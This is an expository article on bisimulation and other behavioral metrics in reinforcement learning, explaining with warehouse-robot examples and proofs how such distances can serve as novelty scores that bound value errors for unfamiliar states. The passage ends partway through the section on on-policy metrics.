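# Behavioral and bisimulation metrics as measures of state novelty

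## What makes a state unfamiliar, and why does the choice of distance matter?

A behavioral metric is a distance between two situations an agent may face, such as two positions of a robot or two moments in a game. It compares what follows from the situations (the rewards, the later situations, the actions they call for) rather than how they look. Behavioral metrics belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. The best-known kind, the bisimulation metric, comes from a notion of equivalence in concurrency theory, the study of processes that run at the same time, as Castro recounts in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). Researchers have mostly used these distances to help an agent treat situations alike when they differ only in unimportant ways.

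The distances may also be useful for safety. An agent that has learned from a limited record of experience will eventually meet situations outside that record, where its predictions may be wrong. A distance can measure how far the present situation is from the record, but the result depends on which distance is used, and the choice is not obvious. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that "out-of-distribution", the usual term for data unlike the training data, has no agreed definition and that its meaning varies by application.

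### States, rewards and value

For a robot that carries parcels along a warehouse corridor, the state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its speed and whether the floor is dry. An action is something the robot can do, such as drive forward or brake. After each action it receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went, such as 10 for a delivery, −50 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A transition is the step from one state to the next. Transitions can be random, so the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action.

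The states, actions, rewards and transitions, together with a discount factor $\gamma$, form a Markov decision process, or MDP. The discount factor is at least 0 and less than 1, and it makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) uses this model, which is standard in the field. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

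With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, a robot that will deliver on its third action from now is in a state worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. Suppose ice on the floor creates a one-in-five chance that the robot slides into a shelf on its second action, ending the trip with a reward of −50. The value drops to $0.8 \times 8.1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 50$, or about −2.5, although the policy and the corridor are the same. The robot can learn of this drop only if its dataset of stored states, actions, rewards and next states contains something like ice. If every recording comes from a dry floor, its estimate may well stay at 8.1.

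### The novelty score

Given a dataset $D$ and a distance $d$, the novelty score of a state is its distance to the nearest state in the data:

$$N(s) = \min_{s_i \in D} d(s, s_i)$$

Robot systems already compute scores of this form. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) describes one that compresses a robot's visual and language features to 64 numbers and takes the Euclidean distance to the nearest training example. The developers chose one neighbor over an average of several because averaging can smooth away isolated, uncommon states. However, with one neighbor, a single stray recording is enough to make a state count as familiar.

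An agent can respond to a high score in several ways. It can stay pessimistic and assume that unfamiliar states are bad until data show otherwise. *DistAL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, has a mild form of this. The reward at each step is minus the distance from the current camera image to its nearest neighbors in the training data, so drifting away from the data lowers the reward. The method also keeps a large penalty for failed episodes, because a robot can stay close to its data without ever finishing the task. An agent can also avoid the unfamiliar region or stop. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a drone in new surroundings could switch to a highly conservative policy or stop operating.

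The remaining option is to ask a mentor who knows what to do when the agent does not. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot compares each observation with stored ones and, when the similarity falls below a threshold, asks a human expert for a natural-language instruction before it acts. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem, but no threshold helps if the distance ranks the states in the wrong order.

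### How appearance misleads

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera delivers 10,000 gray pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the novelty score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest stored image. New wallpaper that changes 4,000 pixels by 0.3 each gives a distance of $\sqrt{4000 \times 0.3^2}$, about 19. With the old wallpaper back up, a small patch of ice ahead that changes 50 pixels by 0.1 each gives a distance of only $\sqrt{50 \times 0.1^2}$, about 0.7. Ordinary camera noise of 0.01 in every pixel gives a distance of 1, which is already larger than the distance due to the ice. Any threshold low enough to detect the ice would therefore also flag the wallpaper and nearly everything else.

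The wallpaper causes a false alarm, which is a high novelty score from a change that does not matter. The ice is a missed hazard, which is a low novelty score in a state that is dangerous in a way the data do not show. False alarms waste the mentor's time and may lead people to ignore the agent's requests, but missed hazards are worse for the robot.

Small but important objects often have little effect on an error summed over pixels. *Dreaming* (2020) describes "object vanishing" in agents that learn by reconstructing their camera images. Small or thin objects contribute so little to the total pixel error that the network often fails to represent them. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports the same problem in the video game Pong, where the ball matters most for choosing an action but contributes little to the pixel error. Both cases concern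 training rather than novelty scores, but a novelty score based on pixel distance sums over pixels in the same way.

The common remedy is to compare embeddings instead of pixels. An encoder, nowadays a neural network, turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers called its embedding. An embedding distance is a distance between two embeddings, such as the Euclidean distance, and it depends on what information the encoder has learned to keep. Training a generic encoder to tell objects apart in photographs does not specifically teach it to separate wet concrete from icy concrete, and may teach it to register wallpaper.

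*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that both errors occur with image classifiers. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its features to detect images of dogs, which it had never seen. The features of dogs and cats overlapped, and the detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random novel image above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Such overlap leads to missed hazards, and no other distance on the same features can fix this where the features coincide. The opposite error arises when features vary for irrelevant reasons. On larger networks, keeping only the feature directions that best distinguished novel images from familiar ones raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed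 the novel images themselves to pick those directions, which an agent cannot do if it doesn't know what novel states it will meet. The directions that worked best for one set of novel images also made detection worse on others.

Features from the robot's own policy should do better, since training has already shaped them for the task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses these features on the grounds that unusual policy embeddings indicate failure more reliably than unusual raw observations. But detectors based on them still raise too many false alarms. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, tested that detector and a similar one on simulated and real robots, with changes that included unfamiliar background objects such as fruit or a pan. The two detectors raised no alarm in only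 54% and 58% of successful runs, compared with 81% for a method that measures how much the actions from two copies of the policy differ. This is indirect evidence about novelty scores, because neither detector computes a nearest-neighbor distance (one measures a network's prediction error, the other a likelihood), but both likewise treat an unusual embedding as a sign of likely failure.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered the images that a robot policy received in simulation. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 in 100 episodes to 17. With rescaled colors, the policy had no failures in 100 episodes. The second result is hard to interpret because the policy failed 43 times with unaltered images and all the runs shared one random seed. Still, the two visible changes had very different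 effects, and an agent cannot tell from the size of a visual change whether it will cause failures.

No distance can flag every failure, because robots also fail in familiar states. *EqC* (2026), which describes a system for robots that keep learning after deployment, stresses that a grip can slip or small control errors can accumulate in a familiar setup. It therefore calls for a human to step in when the policy is failing, not when the scene looks strange. If the dataset already contains such slips, the failure is not a missed hazard in the sense used above, because the estimated value of the state should reflect the danger. The novelty score only marks where the data do not support those estimates.

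### Distances that may be zero

If new wallpaper is not supposed to matter, the distance between the corridor with old wallpaper and the same corridor with new wallpaper should be zero, even though these are two different states. An ordinary metric does not allow this, but a pseudometric can be zero between different states. Like a metric, a pseudometric gives every state a distance of zero to itself, is symmetric, so that $d(s,t) = d(t,s)$, and obeys the triangle inequality $d(s,u) \le d(s,t) + d(t,u)$.

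Castro gives an example of why one would want a distance of zero between states that behave identically. An agent must find the shortest path to a goal in a grid. The grid is then copied exactly, and the agent jumps at random between the two levels as it moves. This doubles the number of states, but the problem is the same because each cell and its copy offer the same rewards and the same prospects. Setting the distance between them to zero removes the duplication.

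Two states at distance zero always have the same novelty score, whatever the dataset contains. The triangle inequality gives $d(s, s_i) \le d(s,t) + d(t, s_i)$ for every stored state $s_i$, and taking the minimum over the data gives $N(s) \le N(t) + d(s,t)$. The same holds with $s$ and $t$ swapped, so the scores are equal when $d(s,t) = 0$. This is desirable when the states differ only in something irrelevant, such as wallpaper. But if the distance between an icy floor and a dry one is zero, no threshold or dataset will make the novelty score distinguish them.

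### What the agent cannot affect

One influential way to decide which differences a distance can safely set to zero is to divide the state into exogenous and endogenous factors. Exogenous factors, such as the weather or the traffic outside a window, evolve without being affected by the agent's actions. The rest are endogenous. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent walking through a park beside a pond. The agent's position on the path is endogenous. The ducks, the swaying trees and the changing light are exogenous. They fill most of the camera image but don't affect where the agent's next step takes it.

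Efroni and colleagues turned this picture into a formal model, the exogenous block MDP. The underlying state is a pair $(s, \xi)$, with $s$ for the endogenous part and $\xi$ for the exogenous part, and the transitions factor:

$$P(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

The agent's actions do not affect $\xi$, and $\xi$ does not affect $s$. The starting values of $s$ and $\xi$ are also independent. "Block" refers to the further assumption that two different underlying states never produce the same observation, so a perfect encoder could always recover $s$ from the camera image.

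The model also assumes that the exogenous part does not affect the reward. The original paper states this in its introduction, but its formal definition splits only the starting distribution and the transitions. Later work makes the assumption explicit. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) define the reward as a function of $s$ and the action alone in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) makes the same assumption for a closely related model. The framework remains in use. For example, *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) applies it to learning from video. In *DMC-VB* (2024), a collection of simulated control tasks with visual distractions, the exogenous factors are the camera viewpoint, the background and the color of the agent's body.

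Under these assumptions a distance can drop $\xi$ entirely and lose nothing that matters for the task. The assumptions are demanding, however, and the warehouse shows where they pinch:

- The robot does not make the ice, so one might take the ice for an exogenous factor. But ice changes what braking does, and the factored equation forbids that, so the model has to count it as part of $s$.
- If the ice is perfectly clear and looks just like dry floor, the block assumption fails, and no distance on single camera images can find it.
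- New wallpaper may mean that the robot is in a new wing of the building, where the floors are different too. The independence assumption rules this out. Where it is false, an alarm at the wallpaper is not so foolish.

The reward assumption is the most questionable. A forklift on a fixed route moves independently of the robot's actions, yet a collision with it would lower the robot's reward. Users of the model handle such cases by choosing what to classify as endogenous. In discussing self-driving cars, *DMC-VB* puts all vehicles and obstacles in the endogenous part and leaves out only the scenery. This works if somebody knows in advance which moving things are dangerous.

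An older model, from *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), allows exogenous factors, which the agent can't control, to add to or subtract from the reward. If the total reward is the sum of an exogenous term and an endogenous term, a policy that is optimal for the endogenous term is optimal for the whole problem. An agent that ignores the exogenous term will then still act well, though it will misjudge how good its situation is. The forklift does not fit this case either, because the penalty for a collision depends on both positions at once and does not split into a sum. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022), which adopts the exogenous block MDP, acknowledges that its definition is stricter than the older one.

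### Four families of distance

The alternatives to comparing states by appearance fall into four families, all of which Echchahed and Castro cover in their survey. Bisimulation metrics and their relatives compare two states by their rewards and by the states that follow. The policy similarity metric compares them by the actions a chosen policy takes in each state and afterward. Temporal distances measure the number of steps from one state to the other. Control-based distances compare only what the agent's actions can influence, usually using an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts an action from the states before and after it.

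## How does a bisimulation metric limit the error in judging a new state by a familiar one?

An agent that reaches a new state $s$ can use what it knows about a familiar state $x$ in its data. It can assume that $s$ is worth about as much as $x$, or it can take the action that works best in $x$. Either guess may be badly wrong if the two states lead to different outcomes. A bisimulation metric limits the error, because the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

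### From equivalent states to a distance

Researchers began with a yes-or-no question, namely whether two states are interchangeable. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that merges states into blocks and so produces a smaller MDP whose solution also solves the original. In 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalence for this purpose and settled on bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action,

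- both states give the same reward, and
- both have the same probability of leading into each block of bisimilar states.

The definition refers to the blocks it defines, but a simple procedure can find them. It starts with all states in one block, then repeatedly splits any block whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching some other block, until no more splits are possible. Two corridor states that differ only in wallpaper stay in the same block, provided the wallpaper doesn't affect rewards or transitions.

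Bisimulation is too strict for an agent that learns from data. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) gives an example with a four-state MDP. Two of the states give no reward, but each has some chance of moving to a state that does. If those chances are 0.100 and 0.101, the two states are not bisimilar, however small the reward. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so an agent that relied on bisimulation would treat nearly every state as new. The paper therefore replaces the relation with a pseudometric that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and otherwise grows smoothly with the differences in rewards and probabilities.

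### The cost of turning one future into another

Rewards can be compared by subtraction, but comparing next states requires a distance between probability distributions, because an action leads to a distribution over next states. The 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance, is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an amount of probability from state $i$ to state $j$ takes effort equal to that amount times $d(i,j)$.

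Suppose that braking in state $s$ brings the warehouse robot to a stop with probability 0.8 and into a shelf with probability 0.2, while in state $x$ the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The optimal plan for turning the outcome distribution of $x$ into that of $s$ moves 0.1 of the probability from "stopped" to "crashed" and leaves the rest in place. If those two outcomes are 50 apart, the probability moved times the distance is 5. If the 0.1 moved instead to a stop slightly farther along the corridor, at a distance of 0.2 from the usual stopping place, the result would be only 0.02. The total variation distance, a simpler measure, depends only on how much probability must move, so it is 0.1 in both cases.

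Formally, a transport plan $\lambda$ is a table of nonnegative numbers in which $\lambda_{ij}$ is the probability shipped from $i$ to $j$. Its rows add up to the first distribution $P$ and its columns to the second distribution $Q$. The distance is

$$W_d(P, Q) = \min_{\lambda} \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

Castro points out that when transitions are deterministic, there is only one plan, and its cost is the distance between the two next states.

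The bisimulation metric adds this cost to the difference in rewards and takes the worst action. In the form that Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use, with $R(s,a)$ for the reward of action $a$ in state $s$, it is

$$d(s,x) = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(x,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x,a)\big) \Big)$$

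Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, interpret this equation as a game. A challenger, who wants to expose a difference between the two states, picks an action in one of them. A matcher must take the same action in the other state but may choose how to pair the random outcomes. The challenger collects the difference between the two rewards, and the game repeats from the resulting pair of next states. The distance is the challenger's discounted total when both play optimally. Ferns and Precup had already proved a closely related result in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*. If the matcher's best pairing is held fixed, the distance is the optimal value of an MDP that runs two copies of the original side by side, with the difference between their rewards as its reward.

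### Why there is only one such distance

The unknown $d$ appears on both sides of the equation because the transport costs depend on it. A solution is a fixed point, meaning a distance that the right-hand side maps to itself. One can look for it by starting with any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result.

If two guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every pair of states, then the average distance that a transport plan moves probability differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them, because every plan moves a total probability of 1. The same bound holds for the minimum over plans. Multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces the bound to $\gamma\varepsilon$. The reward differences are identical for both guesses, and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap. Each update therefore shrinks the largest difference between two guesses to at most $\gamma$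 times its previous size. There can be only one fixed point, because the update would have to bring two different ones closer together, yet it leaves fixed points unchanged. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this fixed point exists and that the guesses converge to it. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) cites the theorem for this purpose.

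The computation converges fairly quickly. Tao and colleagues show that after $n$ rounds, starting from a distance of zero everywhere, the remaining error is at most $\gamma^n \bar{R}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{R}$ is the largest difference in reward between two states under the same action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar{R} = 1$, distances can be as large as 10, and after 44 rounds all of them are within 0.1 of their true values.

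The argument holds only if $\gamma < 1$. Without discounting, the gap may not shrink, and Zurek and colleagues note that there may be infinitely many fixed points. They define the undiscounted distance as the value of the game, which is the smallest fixed point, but this distance can be infinite if the challenger can keep collecting forever.

### The value difference bound

Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of $s$, the highest average return that any policy can achieve from there. The guarantee, which Ferns and colleagues proved in a slightly more general form, is

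$$|V^*(s) - V^*(x)| \le d(s,x)$$

The proof builds up both sides in parallel. Set $V_0 = 0$ for every state, and let

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big)$$

These values converge to $V^*$. Let $d_0 = 0$ as well, and define $d_{n+1}$ by substituting $d_n$ into the right-hand side of the metric's equation. The bound $|V_n(s') - V_n(x')| \le d_n(s',x')$ holds at $n = 0$ because both sides are zero. Assume it holds at round $n$ for all pairs of states, and consider round $n+1$.

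1. The best entries of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. So $|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(x)|$ is at most the largest difference, over actions, between what an action is worth in $s$ and what the same action is worth in $x$.
2. For each action, that difference is at most the reward difference $|R(s,a) - R(x,a)|$ plus $\gamma$ times the difference between the average values of the next states.
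3. Any transport plan pairs the next states of $s$ with those of $x$. The difference between the two average values equals the average, over these pairs, of $V_n(s') - V_n(x')$. By assumption no pair contributes more than $d_n(s',x')$, so the difference is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, whose cost is $W_{d_n}$.

Putting the steps together,

$$|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(x)| \le \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(x,a)| + \gamma\, W_{d_n}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x,a)\big) \Big) = d_{n+1}(s,x)$$

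The bound therefore holds in every round, and it survives in the limit, where $V_n$ becomes $V^*$ and $d_n$ becomes $d$.

*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends bisimulation metrics to continuous state spaces, which matters for a robot whose position and speed can take any value in a range.

### Borrowing a value

An agent rarely knows the exact value of even a familiar state. If its stored estimate for $x$ is off by at most $e$, then the same estimate is off by at most $e + d(s,x)$ when used for $s$. For example, if the robot's estimate for $x$ is 8.1, accurate to within 0.5, and $s$ is at distance 0.3 from $x$, then the optimal value of $s$ lies between 7.3 and 8.9.

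The novelty score of $s$ is $d(s,x)$, its distance to the nearest stored state $x$, measured in the same units as the reward. A score of 0.3 means that judging $s$ by $x$ adds at most 0.3 to the error in value. Pixel distances don't provide this kind of limit. The nearest state doesn't always give the best estimate, because its own value may be less accurate. A state at distance 0.5 with an error of 0.1 gives a tighter estimate than one at distance 0.3 with an error of 0.5.

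The bound applies to optimal values. If the robot has stored the returns of its own imperfect policy, it needs a version of the metric defined for that policy.

### Borrowing an action

Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the average return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterward. Steps 2 and 3 of the proof apply to each action separately, so in the limit $|Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(x,a)| \le d(s,x)$ for every $a$. Let $a^*$ be the best action in $x$. Then

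$$Q^*(s,a^*) \ge Q^*(x,a^*) - d(s,x) = V^*(x) - d(s,x) \ge V^*(s) - 2d(s,x)$$

If the agent takes $x$'s best action in $s$ and acts optimally from then on, it loses at most $2d(s,x)$ in expected return. The bound is twice the distance because that action may be worth up to $d(s,x)$ less in $s$ than in $x$, while another action may be worth up to $d(s,x)$ more.

A small example shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. In $x$, braking and steering both earn 1, and the robot prefers braking. In $s$, braking earns 0.7 and steering earns 1.3. No later step earns any reward. The distance between $x$ and $s$ is 0.3, but a robot that copies its preference for braking from $x$ earns 0.6 less in $s$ than it would by steering, which is twice the distance.

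A robot in a new part of the building may have to borrow at every step. Suppose it always takes the best action of the nearest stored state, and no state it can reach is farther than $D$ from the data. Each step then loses at most $2D$ compared with the best action, and later losses count for less, so the total loss is at most

$$2D + \gamma\, 2D + \gamma^2\, 2D + \dots = \frac{2D}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $D = 0.3$, this comes to 6, ten times the limit for a single borrowed action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so a guarantee of losing at most 6 is weak. At $D = 0.5$ the limit reaches 10, and the guarantee is useless because no policy can lose more than that.

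Tao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers suboptimal policies. They consider an agent that carries a policy from one MDP to another, and the case above is the one where the two MDPs are the same. If the policy is up to $\rho$ worse than optimal in the MDP where the agent learned it, the bound grows by $\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\rho$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier is 19, so a shortfall of 0.1 adds 1.9 to the bound. They tested the bound on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. It held consistently, whereas an earlier empirical measure of similarity between MDPs failed to bound the loss.

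### Why a large distance can be harmless

States separated by a small bisimulation distance must have similar values, but states that are far apart can have similar values too. A simple example has three states, one action and a discount of 0.9.

States $x$ and $s$ each lead only to themselves, and the discount factor is 0.9. State $x$ earns 1 at every step, so it has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. State $s$ earns 0.8 at every step, so it has a value of 8. The bisimulation distance between them satisfies $d = 0.2 + 0.9d$, which gives $d = 2$, the difference between their values.

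State $u$ earns nothing on the first step and $10/9$, or about 1.111, on every later step. Its value is $0.9 \times 11.11 = 10$, the same as that of $x$. The rewards of $u$ and $x$ differ by 1 on the first step and by about 0.111 on every later step. Measured from the second step, the later differences add up to a distance of 1.111, which becomes 1 when discounted by one more step, so the distance between $u$ and $x$ is again 2.

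| State | Rewards | Value | Distance to $x$ | Difference in value from $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 forever | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $s$ | 0.8 forever | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| $u$ | 0 once, then 1.111 forever | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The metric adds up absolute differences in reward, so an early loss and a later gain both increase the distance, even though they cancel out in the value. If $x$ is the only state in the data, $s$ and $u$ get the same novelty score. An agent that judges both by $x$ overestimates the value of $s$ by 2 but makes no error for $u$. For an agent concerned only with value, an alarm at $u$ would be false.

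The bound's tightness in practice depends on the MDP and the discount factor $\gamma$. Ferns and colleagues merged nearby states of a 5-by-5 grid world and compared the resulting value errors with the bound. The bound rose and fell much as the true error did, but it became looser as $\gamma$ increased.

### How the weights change the bound

Published versions of the metric do not all weigh rewards and transitions in the same way. The original has a weight $c_R$ on the reward difference and a weight $c_T$ on the transport cost:

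$$d(s,x) = \max_a \Big( c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(x,a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid x,a)\big) \Big)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, distances also lie between 0 and 1. The bound becomes $c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(x)| \le d(s,x)$, which holds if $c_T$ is at least $\gamma$. Ferns and colleagues suggest $c_T = \gamma$ and $c_R = 1-\gamma$. In the example above, the distance from $s$ to $x$ is then 0.2 instead of 2, and dividing it by $c_R = 0.1$ gives the same limit of 2 on the difference in value. Only the units change, but anyone who sets an alarm threshold needs to know which units apply, because a threshold of 0.5 would flag $s$ at a distance of 2 but not at 0.2.

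Changing $c_T$ can affect both whether the distances bound the differences in value and which state looks more novel. If $c_R$ stays at 1 and the true discount at 0.9, raising $c_T$ to 0.95 doubles the distance from $s$ to $x$ to 4 and increases the distance from $u$ to $x$ to about 3.1. Both distances still bound the differences in value, but more loosely. Lowering $c_T$ to 0.5 gives distances of 0.4 for $s$ and about 1.1 for $u$. The distance for $s$ is then far below the true difference in value of 2, so it no longer bounds it. $s$ looks more novel than $u$ at the higher weight but less novel at the lower one, because $s$ differs from $x$ a little at every step while $u$ differs mostly at the start.

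Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong work out what it takes to repair the bound when $c_T$ is smaller than $\gamma$. Their result is for metrics tied to a policy, which makes no difference here because there is only one action. With rewards between 0 and 1,

$$c_R\,|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(x)| \le d(s,x) + \frac{2c_R(\gamma - c_T)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c_T)}$$

For $c_R = 1$, $c_T = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra term is 16, which makes the bound useless when no two values can differ by more than 10. Even with $c_T = 0.89$, the term is about 1.8. Yet Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong got surprisingly strong task performance with $c_T$ below $\gamma$. Such a metric may therefore be good for learning a task even though it gives little assurance about how much the values of two states differ.

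### The worst action

The metric is pessimistic because it takes the maximum over actions, so a single action can put two states far apart even if no sensible agent would take it. Suppose the warehouse has two similar corridors, one ending in a padded wall and the other in a concrete one. Ramming the padded wall earns −5 and ramming the concrete one earns −50. The corridors are then at least 45 apart, although a robot that never rams walls would do equally well in both.

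Castro gives an example of two states with the same optimal value, $10K$ at a discount of 0.9, where the best action is $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. The metric matches actions by name, comparing $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$, so the distance between the states is $10K$. Since $K$ can be any positive number, the distance between two equally valuable states can be arbitrarily large.

Whether the distance of $10K$ is too pessimistic depends on what the agent wants to reuse from the familiar state. The distance overstates the difference in value, but it is justified as a warning about actions, because an agent that copied action $a$ into the state where $b$ is best would lose at least $K$. Pessimism about bad actions can also be useful. A robot that may slip or malfunction could benefit from knowing that a mistake in one corridor would be much worse than the same mistake in the other, and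 Castro accepts that worst-case comparisons are desirable for guaranteeing safe behavior.

One alternative, the lax bisimulation metric, lets the matcher in the game answer with any action. In Castro's example, it pairs $a$ with $b$ and gives a distance of zero. Zurek and colleagues show that the lax distance is never larger than the ordinary one and still bounds the difference in optimal value. But to borrow actions under this metric, the agent needs to know which action in $s$ corresponds to which action in $x$. The lax metric also remains pessimistic about bad actions, since the challenger can still pick one and the matcher must answer it. Metrics tied to a policy avoid this pessimism by averaging over the actions the policy takes.

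### What exact computation costs

Computing the metric exactly means solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action, and doing so again in every round. Ferns and colleagues put the total at the order of

$$|A|\,|S|^4 \log|S|\, \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln c_T}$$

operations for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and an accuracy of $\delta$. A toy warehouse with 1,000 states and 5 actions would take around $10^{15}$ operations at $c_T = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and doubling the number of states would multiply that by more than 16. The method also needs a list of all the states. A camera with 10,000 pixels has far too many possible images for any list, and a continuous state space has no such list at all.

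Several shortcuts help with small problems. Ferns and colleagues tried a variant that treats all pairs of states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart when comparing transition probabilities. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster in their experiments, and its distances still bound the differences in value because they are never smaller than those of the full metric. But at high discount factors it was of little use for grouping states, since it jumped from merging none of them to merging them all. Zurek and colleagues applied a standard algorithm for solving games to ten random MDPs and reached accurate distances in far fewer rounds than plain iteration. Both shortcuts still require a full table of states.

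They also require the transition probabilities, which a robot in a real building does not have. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an algorithm that estimates the distance from sampled transitions alone. The algorithm treats the metric as a single transport problem between two random processes unfolding over time, and solves that problem as a linear program. The processes include no choice of action, so the method applies to an agent with a fixed policy but does not handle the maximum over actions.

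Tao and colleagues derive a formula for how many samples of each action in each state are enough to estimate the full metric to a given accuracy. With 20 states, a discount of 0.9 and rewards that differ by at most 1, the formula gives about 600 million samples per state and action to get within 0.1 of the true distance with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and many problems will need far fewer, but it grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

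### What the guarantees assume

All of these bounds hold for the true metric, computed from the true rewards and transition probabilities in both states. This condition is hard to meet for a novelty score, because the agent has no data on the new state and has to predict what its actions lead to there. If the distance it computes could be too small by as much as $\eta$, the limit on the error in value becomes $e + d(s,x) + \eta$, where $d(s,x)$ is now the computed distance. The theory does not supply $\eta$ for a state that the agent has never visited, and neural networks that approximate the metric add errors of their own. For example, a robot that has driven only on dry floors may predict that its brakes will work as usual on ice. It will then compute a distance near zero, and the bound will seem to show that its old value estimate still holds on ice, even though that estimate is badly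 wrong there.

The reward also has to be right, because the metric measures only differences that eventually affect the reward. If the warehouse's designers forgot to penalize scratches on the shelves, two routes that differ only in how badly the robot scrapes the shelves are at distance zero. The bound still holds, but it limits the error in values that don't count the damage.

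## What happens to the distance when the policy changes?

To avoid the pessimism of taking the worst over all actions, Castro tied the bisimulation metric to a single policy. Suppose the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The average reward in $s$ and the distribution over next states are then

$$R_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, R(s,a), \qquad P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

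The on-policy bisimulation metric is the solution of

$$d_\pi(s,x) = |R_\pi(s) - R_\pi(x)| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The maximum over actions is gone. In its place is a guarantee about the value of this one policy, which Castro proved by the same kind of induction as for optimal values:

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(x)| \le d_\pi(s,x)$$

The metric also no longer matches actions by name. The two states in Castro's earlier example have different best actions, and the all-action metric put them $10K$ apart. Under the optimal policy, their distance is zero because both earn $K$ at every step.

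### Left or right

Suppose the warehouse robot can turn left or right at each of two junctions, $s$ and $t$, and the episode ends after the turn. Every turn earns 1 except turning right at $t$, which leads down a flight of stairs and earns −10. If the policy turns right with probability $p$, its average reward is 1 at $s$ and $(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$ at $t$. There are no later rewards, so the on-policy distance between $s$ and $t$ is $11p$.

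| Chance of turning right | Value of $s$ | Value of $t$ | On-policy distance | All-action distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | −10 | 11 | 11 |

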